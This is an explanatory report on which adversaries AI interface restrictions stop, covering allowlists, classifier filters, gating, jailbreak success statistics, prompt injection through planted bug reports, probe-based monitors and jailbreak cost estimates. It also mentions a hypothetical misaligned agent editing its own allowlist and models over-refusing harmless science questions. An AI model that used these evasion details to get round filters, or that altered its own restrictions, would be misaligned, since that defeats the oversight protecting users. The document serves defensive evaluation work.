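# Which adversaries interface restrictions on AI models actually stop

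## The restrictions, the adversaries and how to match them

General-purpose AI models write software, explain chemistry and search programs for security flaws. The skill that helps an engineer repair a flaw also helps an intruder exploit it, so a company that has trained such a model has to decide how much of that skill to make available. One common approach is an interface restriction, which limits what people can ask of a model or do through it without changing the model's abilities.

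Three kinds of restriction matter most. A tool allowlist is a fixed list of actions that software will carry out for a model, such as reading a file or sending a message. A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model (a classifier), that blocks forbidden requests or answers. Gating limits access to a model, or to one of its abilities, to people who meet a condition such as paying, proving their identity or passing vetting.

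The clearest working case dates from June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters on cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects, and gave a small number of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those filters. Both run on the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the test report published alongside them. The company kept the arrangement in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

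Those filters make a large difference to how much hacking help users can get. Anthropic had its models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with the browser's outer defences removed. Mythos 5, unfiltered, succeeded in 88.4% of trials, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On most interfaces, when Fable 5's filters flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The public therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8's hacking ability, unless they get past the filters and gain access to Mythos 5's.

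Whether a restriction counts as protection depends on the adversary, so each assessment has to pair one restriction with one adversary. A filter that stops a curious teenager does nothing about a spy who has copied the model's weights and runs them at home. A strict identity check on users doesn't stop a stranger who attacks through text the model reads.

### One request, there and back

Mender is an invented AI assistant that maintains software for a million users. Its four tools let it read a project's files and the bug reports people send in, edit files in a separate copy of the project, run the project's tests on a machine with no internet connection, and post messages to the project's public discussion page. Two filters, one on requests and one on answers, block help with hacking. Together they miss 5% of forbidden requests in the company's own tests. Security professionals who prove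 their identity and employer can apply to work without the hacking filters. Business customers can pay for fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. Forty employees can use an unrestricted version, which runs without filters or refusals, for testing. The company keeps the weights on its servers.

Suppose a user asks Mender to find out why a payment page crashes and to fix it. Gating acts first, when the user signs in. Mender's software looks up the account and selects which copy of the model will answer and which filters will apply. Then, before the request reaches the model, the request filter scores it and either passes it on or stops it.

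The model now reads the request. It can only produce text, so to get a file it writes a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and gives the details, for ordinary software outside the model to carry out. The software runs the call only if it names one of the four tools on the allowlist. A call to any other tool, such as one that transfers money, has no effect, even if the user has persuaded the model to make it or the model is confused.

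The file's contents then go back into the model's input, together with any bug report the model asked for. Anyone can send in a bug report, so the input can now include a stranger's words as well as the user's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July, describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls before they reach the tools. This exchange between model and tools may repeat dozens of times. Finally, the answer filter reads the model's answer to the user and passes or blocks it.

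Some real filters work partly inside the model. Fable 5's screening for hacking starts with a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Anything suspicious goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block it. In a test of attack-building, Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 episodes, but on average only after 27 turns, so much of a long job can be done before a filter stops it. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the filters conservatively, that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and that some of what they catch is harmless.

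An allowlist specifies which actions are permitted, so a mistake in it usually blocks something useful, and somebody corrects it after a user complains. Mistakes in a filter, which specifies what to block, go unnoticed in ordinary use because they let things through. However, an allowlist restricts the kind of action, regardless of its purpose. Mender's allowlist permits posting a message, for example, even if the message gives away a password.

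### Refusals and missing abilities

Models also decline requests without any filter, because developers reward them during training for turning down harmful tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safeguards of this sort, "baked into the model parameters", from those that a company places around a running model. Trained refusal is strong but imperfect. Anthropic put 61 malicious coding requests to Claude Opus 5 ten times each, without the additional safeguards that may surround it in use, and the model refused 89% of the time.

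Models can keep abilities that they refuse to use. Anthropic tests for these abilities with an unrestricted version of the model, which it calls "helpful-only". In a simulated social-media campaign to reduce turnout for a candidate, the unrestricted Opus 5 had a median score of 23.5 out of 32 for execution, while the fully trained model refused to take part.

Refusals therefore share the main property of an interface restriction, which is that the model could do something but doesn't. But refusals are trained into the weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies the refusals too, while a filter stays on the company's servers. More training can also weaken or remove the refusals without changing the filter.

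Capability removal goes further and produces a model without the dangerous ability, either by leaving material out of its training or by training the ability away. Where this works, neither clever wording nor theft can unlock the ability, though developers have found it hard to do robustly. It also takes the ability away from every user. A version of Mender that knew nothing about security flaws could not repair them, and the company would have to build a second model for its approved security professionals. With interface restrictions, one set of weights serves both groups, which is most of their appeal but also why a single failure can expose so much.

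### The adversaries by what they hold

Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of releasing a model by how much access they give, from use through one application, to use through code, to use with fine-tuning, to downloadable weights. Most adversaries fit somewhere on such a scale, but the hijacker and the model itself do not.

| Adversary | Access held | In Mender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser | Text only, with no special skill | A user who asks for hacking help a few times and gives up |
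| Skilled jailbreaker | Text only, with time, know-how and perhaps a script | A user who hunts for a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets a model to give what its safeguards should block |
| Person who passes or cheats an identity check | Text, with fewer filters in the way | An applicant with false papers, or with true papers and bad intentions |
| Outsider who hijacks an agent | Something the agent will read | A stranger who hides instructions in a bug report |
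| Fine-tuning customer | The power to train a copy of the model further | A business whose training examples wear away the refusals |
| Insider | Staff rights | One of the 40 employees, or someone with an employee's login |
| Weight thief | A copy of the weights | Anyone who gets the file off the servers |
| The model itself | Its own answers and tool calls | Mender, if it pursues aims of its own |

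The hijacker's victim is the account holder. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, reads a lot of text its user didn't write. Anthropic points out that one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, and the attacker doesn't need to know whose agent it is.

The table lists the model itself as an adversary because it could be misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned model pursues aims they did not intend. Mender's filters act only when a person asks for hacking help, so a misaligned Mender could do damage during a legitimate repair without triggering them.

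Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. Many current alignment techniques make a model do what people want more reliably, which plausibly makes it more useful to people who want to do something terrible. They are writing about a future AI that is better than humans at virtually all thinking, though they allow that a milder form of this tradeoff may exist today. Choosing restrictions requires only the narrower point that a good record against human misusers is no evidence that a restriction would stop a misaligned model.

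### Four questions for each pair

The same four questions apply to every pairing of a restriction with an adversary.

1. Must this adversary pass through the restriction?
2. Can they change it, or change the model behind it?
3. How many attempts do they get?
4. Could they get the same help elsewhere?

A plan of the system and a list of who holds which permissions will largely show whether an adversary must pass through a restriction and whether they can change it. The adversary's attempts and alternatives have to be measured.

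The question of whether an adversary must pass through a restriction comes from a computer security rule known since the mid-1970s as complete mediation, which says that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The rule covers start-up, repair and maintenance as well as ordinary use. It requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Relying on the result of an earlier check is suspect, because the right answer may have changed since. Mender's owners would need to find out whether the filters also cover the fine-tuned copies and any copy an engineer left running on a test server. They would also need to know whether a security professional approved in March still has that approval in June, after leaving the job. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters, so improving the filters doesn't stop the thief.

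Complete mediation is necessary for AI models but not sufficient, because filters make errors. A traditional file system can compare a name with a list exactly, while a filter has to estimate whether a request is forbidden. Mender's filters can check every request and still miss one forbidden request in twenty.

Adversaries differ in how much of the system they can change. A text-only user can change only the wording of the next request. A fine-tuning customer can change the weights, and perhaps the refusals with them, but not the filters. Some employees may be able to change both the weights and the filters. An agent can sometimes change its own restrictions through its tools. For example, if Mender's allowlist were stored in a file inside the project Mender was editing, an ordinary edit could add entries to the list.

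Attempts matter because a safeguard that misses a little each time can miss a lot in the end. Let m be the share of forbidden requests that a filter misses. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − m. If attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − m)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)^n

With Mender's m of 5%, three attempts give an attacker about a 14% chance and a hundred give about 99%.

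| Share missed (m) | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

When the chances are small, they depend almost entirely on m times n. A filter that is ten times better means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which is a serious burden for a person typing but trivial for a script.

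Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests get past a filter more easily than others. A filter might have a 50% chance of missing each of ten forbidden requests and always catch another ninety, however often they are tried. Its average miss rate across the hundred would be 5%, the same as Mender's. Three attempts at each request would get about nine of the hundred through, and a hundred attempts would get ten through, whereas the formula predicts 14 and 99.

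Measured success rates fall between that toy case and the formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong hijacking attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would have given 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Successes were more clustered in a test of agents that operate a computer's screen, where Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.8, 7.14% of all attempts succeeded. Seven of the scenarios withstood every attempt, though each would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so if the attempts were independent.

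Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a better formula. They let the chance of success vary from request to request along a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts, n, is large, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where α is small if many requests have almost no chance of getting through. Each tenfold rise in attempts then divides that share by a constant, so success keeps rising, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts. In the Gray Swan figures, the share fell from 66% at ten attempts to 37% at a hundred; the same ratio once more would put success at a thousand attempts at about 79%.

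Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. A later paper, *Escaping Alignment* (2026), disputes the exact curve. It uses a log-normal spread of odds and finds no clean power law, but still attributes the curve to how the odds vary between requests. For a tester, the curve's shape matters less than measuring at more than one number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, Feng and colleagues found that one attack method trailed another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

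Independence can fail in the attacker's favour as well. The simple formula assumes that nobody learns from a failure, and skilled attackers do.

A ban limits n, the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues list monitoring users as one way to find malicious ones and cut them off, but warn that some misuse is hard to detect and that enforcement can hinder useful safety research. Suppose Mender closes the account with probability d after each failed attempt. If attempts are otherwise independent, an attacker who continues until success or closure succeeds with probability m / (m + d − md). At m = 5% and d = 20%, that probability is 21%, whereas unlimited attempts would make success practically certain. Using five accounts in a row raises it to 69%. A ban therefore hinders an attacker about as much as the money and trouble of getting a new account, which depend on the gate. Some adversaries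 have no account to lose. The hijacker gets another attempt whenever another agent reads the planted text, and the thief can keep trying on private machines.

An adversary may also have no need for this model. The relevant measure is the capability gain, meaning what an adversary can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. Bengio and colleagues discuss the same idea as "marginal risk" for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They caution that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks harmless compared with the last.

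Mender's owners could measure the gain by giving the same hacking tasks to the best open-weight model and to their own unrestricted version. If the open-weight model does as well, the filters keep the company's model from being used in attacks but protect almost nobody. If it lags as far as Opus 4.8 lagged behind Mythos 5 on Firefox, the filters are withholding capability that attackers can't get from an open-weight model. Either result holds only until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

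## Casual misusers

A casual misuser asks a model directly for something forbidden, or pastes in a trick from a website, and gives up after a few minutes. Filters and refusals work best against this person. Three attempts at Mender's filters succeed only about 14% of the time, and someone with no skill has little idea what to change after a failure. They may also want to keep their account because they use it for work or homework. RAND (2026), a US research institute, makes a similar distinction for biological weapons. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone person with little money or expertise, but a well-funded group or a state is harder to stop.

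Copied jailbreaks weaken this protection. Some circulate widely online, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, while people who discover others keep them secret so that companies won't fix them. A casual misuser will mostly come across the public ones, which companies can also read about but don't always fix. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a test of ten commercial models from 2025, found that direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded 33.8% of the time, and that one published jailbreak raised the rate to 86.0%. The models are old now, but the gap is a good reason to test direct requests and copied jailbreaks separately.

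### How to test for them

Mender's owners could start with plain requests for hacking help, then add the most widely shared jailbreaks, copied verbatim. It is harder to imitate how long a casual misuser would keep trying. One way is to pay fifty people with no security background to try to get a particular piece of forbidden help, and let them stop when they would normally lose interest.

The owners should count misses per request and per conversation. If a tester sends five requests and Mender answers only the last, the miss rate is 20% per request, but the tester still gets the forbidden help. The owners should also count the harmless requests that the filters block. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of over 1,010 hostile prompts written by experts, pairs each with a harmless counterpart, so a model can't get a good overall result by refusing everything.

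Testing has to cover the whole product as well as its parts. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that, with its filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. Every variant with the full safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the filters. If SecureBio had tested only the full product, it would have missed that the early variant had almost stopped refusing these requests, but the product would have looked defenceless in a test of the model without its filters.

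Refusal rates change after launch because companies keep adjusting their filters. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models over time with 542 biology prompts written by specialists. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%. The rate for xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% in early November. There is also no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out, so a buyer can't simply compare two companies' own scores.

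### The cost of false blocks

Strict filters also block people with good reasons to ask. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of SecureBio's hazardous prompts but answered only 37% of its harmless and borderline ones. A week later it answered 57% of them and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones, so at least some of the earlier strictness had added almost no safety. Grok 4.7 answered 97 to 99% of the harmless and borderline prompts but let through about a fifth of the hazardous ones. The test prompts are deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous, so ordinary users would see far fewer blocks.

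LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine science questions more often than questions with a concealed biological risk, possibly because the safeguards react to alarming words. If so, they would still catch most casual misusers, who don't disguise what they want, but they would also catch honest biologists. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes* reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

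Even a very accurate filter blocks more innocent people than misusers, because there are so many more innocent people. Suppose that in one month 1,000 of Mender's million users ask for forbidden hacking help three times each, and the other 999,000 each send 20 harmless requests. If attempts are independent, the filters stop about 857 of the 1,000 misusers. If the filters also block just one harmless request in a thousand, they block nearly 20,000 harmless requests from about 19,800 people, or about 23 innocent users for every misuser stopped.

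The same arithmetic limits how quickly a company can ban people. If Mender closed accounts after one block, about 95% of them would belong to innocent users. If it waited for a second block, it would close only about 190 innocent users' accounts and still catch 993 of the 1,000 misusers.

In practice the second rule would do worse than that, because the same users tend to be blocked by mistake repeatedly. Somebody who maintains a password library may trigger the hacking filter every day, while most users never do. A two-block rule would therefore mainly affect people whose legitimate work is closest to the forbidden subject. Mender has an approval scheme for these users, but it helps only those who have applied.

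### Five turns without skill

Some people with no special skill will rephrase a refused request and try again. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, measured how often this works in tests for the technology company Cisco. They sent the same 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They also ran 6,986 attacks across 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against six of the models.

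| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models but did badly on single prompts, so one kind of test can't replace the other. Cisco concluded that none of these models was safe under repeated attack.

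In July, Digital Trends relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on biological weapons within five turns. Chang thinks someone who keeps trying long enough can get past any model's protections. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) puts an 88% success rate next to that claim in its headline. The number matches the May result for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, which covers every kind of forbidden content in Cisco's collection, including profanity and hate speech, rather than bioweapon requests alone.

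Cisco's rates are too high for a casual misuser because security researchers built the prompt collection, deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, and tested the models without the filters a finished product has. Conley and Chang, by contrast, report success per attack, with about 4.8 attacks in each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11% per attack could mean that attackers got something in 11% of conversations, if the successes were clustered together, or in more than half, if they were spread out.

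The most worrying result about casual misusers is that the choice of strategy made little difference on average. Across all the models, each of the five main strategies succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time, including rewording a refused request, which anyone might try. An unskilled user can probably get some forbidden material out of many bare models in five turns. We can't tell from Cisco's tests how often this would work against a filtered product on a subject its maker guards closely.

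Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a jailbreak attack seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. In December, iAfrica reported that Gray Swan also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, but gave no rates for repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, five of them would raise the biological figures to about 14% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 27% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan collects its attacks from public competitions, so a beginner working alone should succeed less often.

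In one of those competitions, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a group of models over twelve days in November, trying to break their safeguards. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance, nearly everyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once. Many people may have sent only a few messages and left, as casual misusers do. Even so, those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that a minority has a skill the others lack.

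In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they triggered safeguards on all four, got past them, and got each chatbot to provide usable information for planning an attack in under 12 hours of testing. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience.

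A casual misuser spends far less than twelve hours, and one who quit after ten minutes might have seen only refusals. The threat of losing an account did little, however. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. OpenAI later took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reran them on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them.

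### What happened in real cases

Real misusers have often faced weaker restrictions than the testers did, or none at all. Digital Trends reports that after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking it about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these conversations, but a ban doesn't remove information a user already has. It is unclear how many of those users meant any harm.

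Lone attackers have also consulted chatbots. On New Year's Day 2025 a US soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. OpenAI said that the model had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. ChatGPT was trained to refuse dangerous requests, but by this account it mostly answered his questions, and its warnings did not deter him. If the information was already online, as OpenAI said, he might have found it with a few web searches had ChatGPT refused.

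After the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold. The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI found after the shooting that the attacker had a second account.

In the largest case, in late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X needed no trick to misuse Grok. They asked it, under other people's photographs, to show the people in them in bikinis or less, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI's written rules prohibited pornographic images of real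 people, but any filters it had let most of these requests through.

X introduced restrictions during this period. On January 9 it limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still make images. Five days later it said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The flood of public images subsided, but the restriction covered only the public account. When Reuters reporters then gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and their colleagues, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 prompts.

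None of these cases shows how many people give up after a block or how many switch to another model. A company can see that an account is no longer used, but not that its owner has opened a competitor's chatbot or downloaded an open-weight model. Switching could easily be worthwhile, since the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak differs more than a hundredfold between leading models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If half of the 857 misusers whom Mender's filters stop each month got the same help elsewhere, the filters would prevent about 430 cases of misuse a month. Mender's owners could get a first estimate by letting their fifty paid testers use any other chatbot after a block and recording how many do.

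## Skilled jailbreakers

A skilled jailbreaker uses each refusal to work out what to change, then tries again. The usual goal is a universal jailbreak, one that works on most forbidden requests in a field, because a serious project involves dozens of questions and a trick that works on only one of them is little help. Mender's 5% miss rate is a poor guide to this adversary's chances because the company measured it on a fixed set of requests, while a skilled attacker writes new ones until something gets through.

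### How a modern filter works

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They are based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of request and answer to block, and of similar but harmless kinds to allow. A language model writes many example conversations for each entry. Software then rewords and translates the examples and adds versions that imitate known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains small models on the results to score new text for harmfulness. If a new danger appears, the company extends the list and generates more examples without waiting for real attacks.

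In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through. The second classifier did not receive the request, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the request first and then checks the answer, as it is written, in the context of the whole conversation.

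This made the filter take about 50% more compute to run, since a larger model now had to check every answer. Anthropic's engineers reduced the compute by checking in two stages. The first stage uses little compute, screens all traffic, and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate check that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra compute but doesn't block anyone, so that stage can be very sensitive.

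In the final version, the first stage is a probe of the activations that the model computes anyway for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. One odd token can make z jump, so the system uses a running average of z over recent tokens.

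Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation, while many harmful conversations begin innocently. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to score every innocent opening as somewhat suspicious. Cunningham's team instead weighted the error at each token in proportion to the exponential of the averaged z. This barely penalizes the probe for scoring the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as innocent, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless one.

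The probe takes very little compute. In a worked example with a mid-sized open-weight model, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe's and 45% on the classifier's. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. An attacker has to find a request that looks innocent to the classifier and also produces innocent-looking activations inside the model.

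OpenAI adopted a similar design in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If the activations of its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. Another monitor sorts conversations by topic and sends those about biology, chemistry or hacking to a model trained to apply OpenAI's rules. On deliberately difficult test cases, this monitor caught 94.8% of those about biology but only 80.6% of those about hacking. Hacking is harder to filter partly because so much legitimate work resembles it, a problem Mender also faces.

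### Bounty hunters and full-time experts

Anthropic first tested its filters by offering rewards for breaking them. In Sharma and colleagues' main test, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one universal jailbreak. Nobody got all ten answered in full, but this prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The team then built a more permissive version and tested it with synthetic jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time against the unfiltered model and 4.4% against the filtered one.

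The more permissive version did worse against people. In February 2025, Anthropic put it online for a week and challenged the public to get past eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% was a fair measure of resistance to machine-written attacks prepared in advance, but it didn't predict what persistent people would find in a week.

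Cunningham and colleagues tested the newer designs by again paying people to look for universal jailbreaks, this time with eight target questions. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it drew answers to at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
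|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took its finder 30 hours. That is probably a real improvement, but the numbers are small. If the final design were as vulnerable as the oldest one, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

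The reductions in computing and refusals are much clearer. The new filter adds less than a twenty-fifth of the computing that the old one did. It would have refused 0.05% of requests in December 2025, when Anthropic ran it on live traffic without letting it block anything. Cunningham's team compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design, though the team's rebuilt version of it refused only 0.073%. At 0.05%, Mender would refuse about 10,000 of the 20 million harmless requests it gets in a month.

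The zeros in the table cover only people in the bounty programme. Expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's red team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and these jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the effort required has risen a lot. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and an already public jailbreak to get help with biological misuse from the first system. The second took over seven hours and a new jailbreak, and a beginner would probably need far longer.

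Seven hours is close to the best case for a defender. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of that red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The time also varies between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models. The institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Companies that invested in defences got them only for the subjects they invested in, so a buyer who reads that a model resisted experts for hours on one subject should not assume it would do so on others.

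Bounty hunters spent 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, while the institute's experts usually need less than a day to find one. Most bounty hunters find nothing, so the total mainly measures how many people took part. The institute's experts do this for a living, build on their earlier attacks and often get inside information. A company that wants to know about its most dangerous outside attackers should therefore look at its best tester's time and give the total much less weight.

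Two competent tests of the same model can produce very different results, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release on July 9, the institute tested the model's safeguards in several rounds, and after each round OpenAI fixed what the institute had found. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and some kept working through long tasks such as finding flaws and building attacks. The week after the release, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 different jailbreaks on the released model and found none that was universal.

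The fixes may explain part of the difference. Access explains another part, since the institute, unlike real attackers, could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time which requests the monitor flagged. The institute could also adapt its attacks as it went, whereas FAR.AI tested a fixed list. OpenAI reports that the institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They don't say who found it or when, so it could be a new jailbreak found after FAR.AI's test or one the institute had already reported. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so at least one person behind its clean result for this model didn't take it to mean that the model was secure.

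### FAR.AI's price list

The hours a jailbreak takes depend on who is attempting it, so FAR.AI tried to measure resistance in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Software generated 1,000 random combinations of them, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team tested the combinations on forbidden requests in five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject.

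| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Average spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost to one attacker (median subject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline comparison sets $58 and $278 against "over $14,200", but these come from different calculations. The two small figures are what FAR.AI spent on random combinations for each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and dozens of finds may be variations on a single idea. For the last column, Timm and colleagues therefore estimated what one attacker would spend before finding the first:

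cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

In this estimate, the attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining combinations on about a hundred requests each and stops at the first reliable one. The estimate rises if the successful combinations closely resemble each other. By this method, the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is at least 87-fold, and the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and those two models is at least 36-fold.

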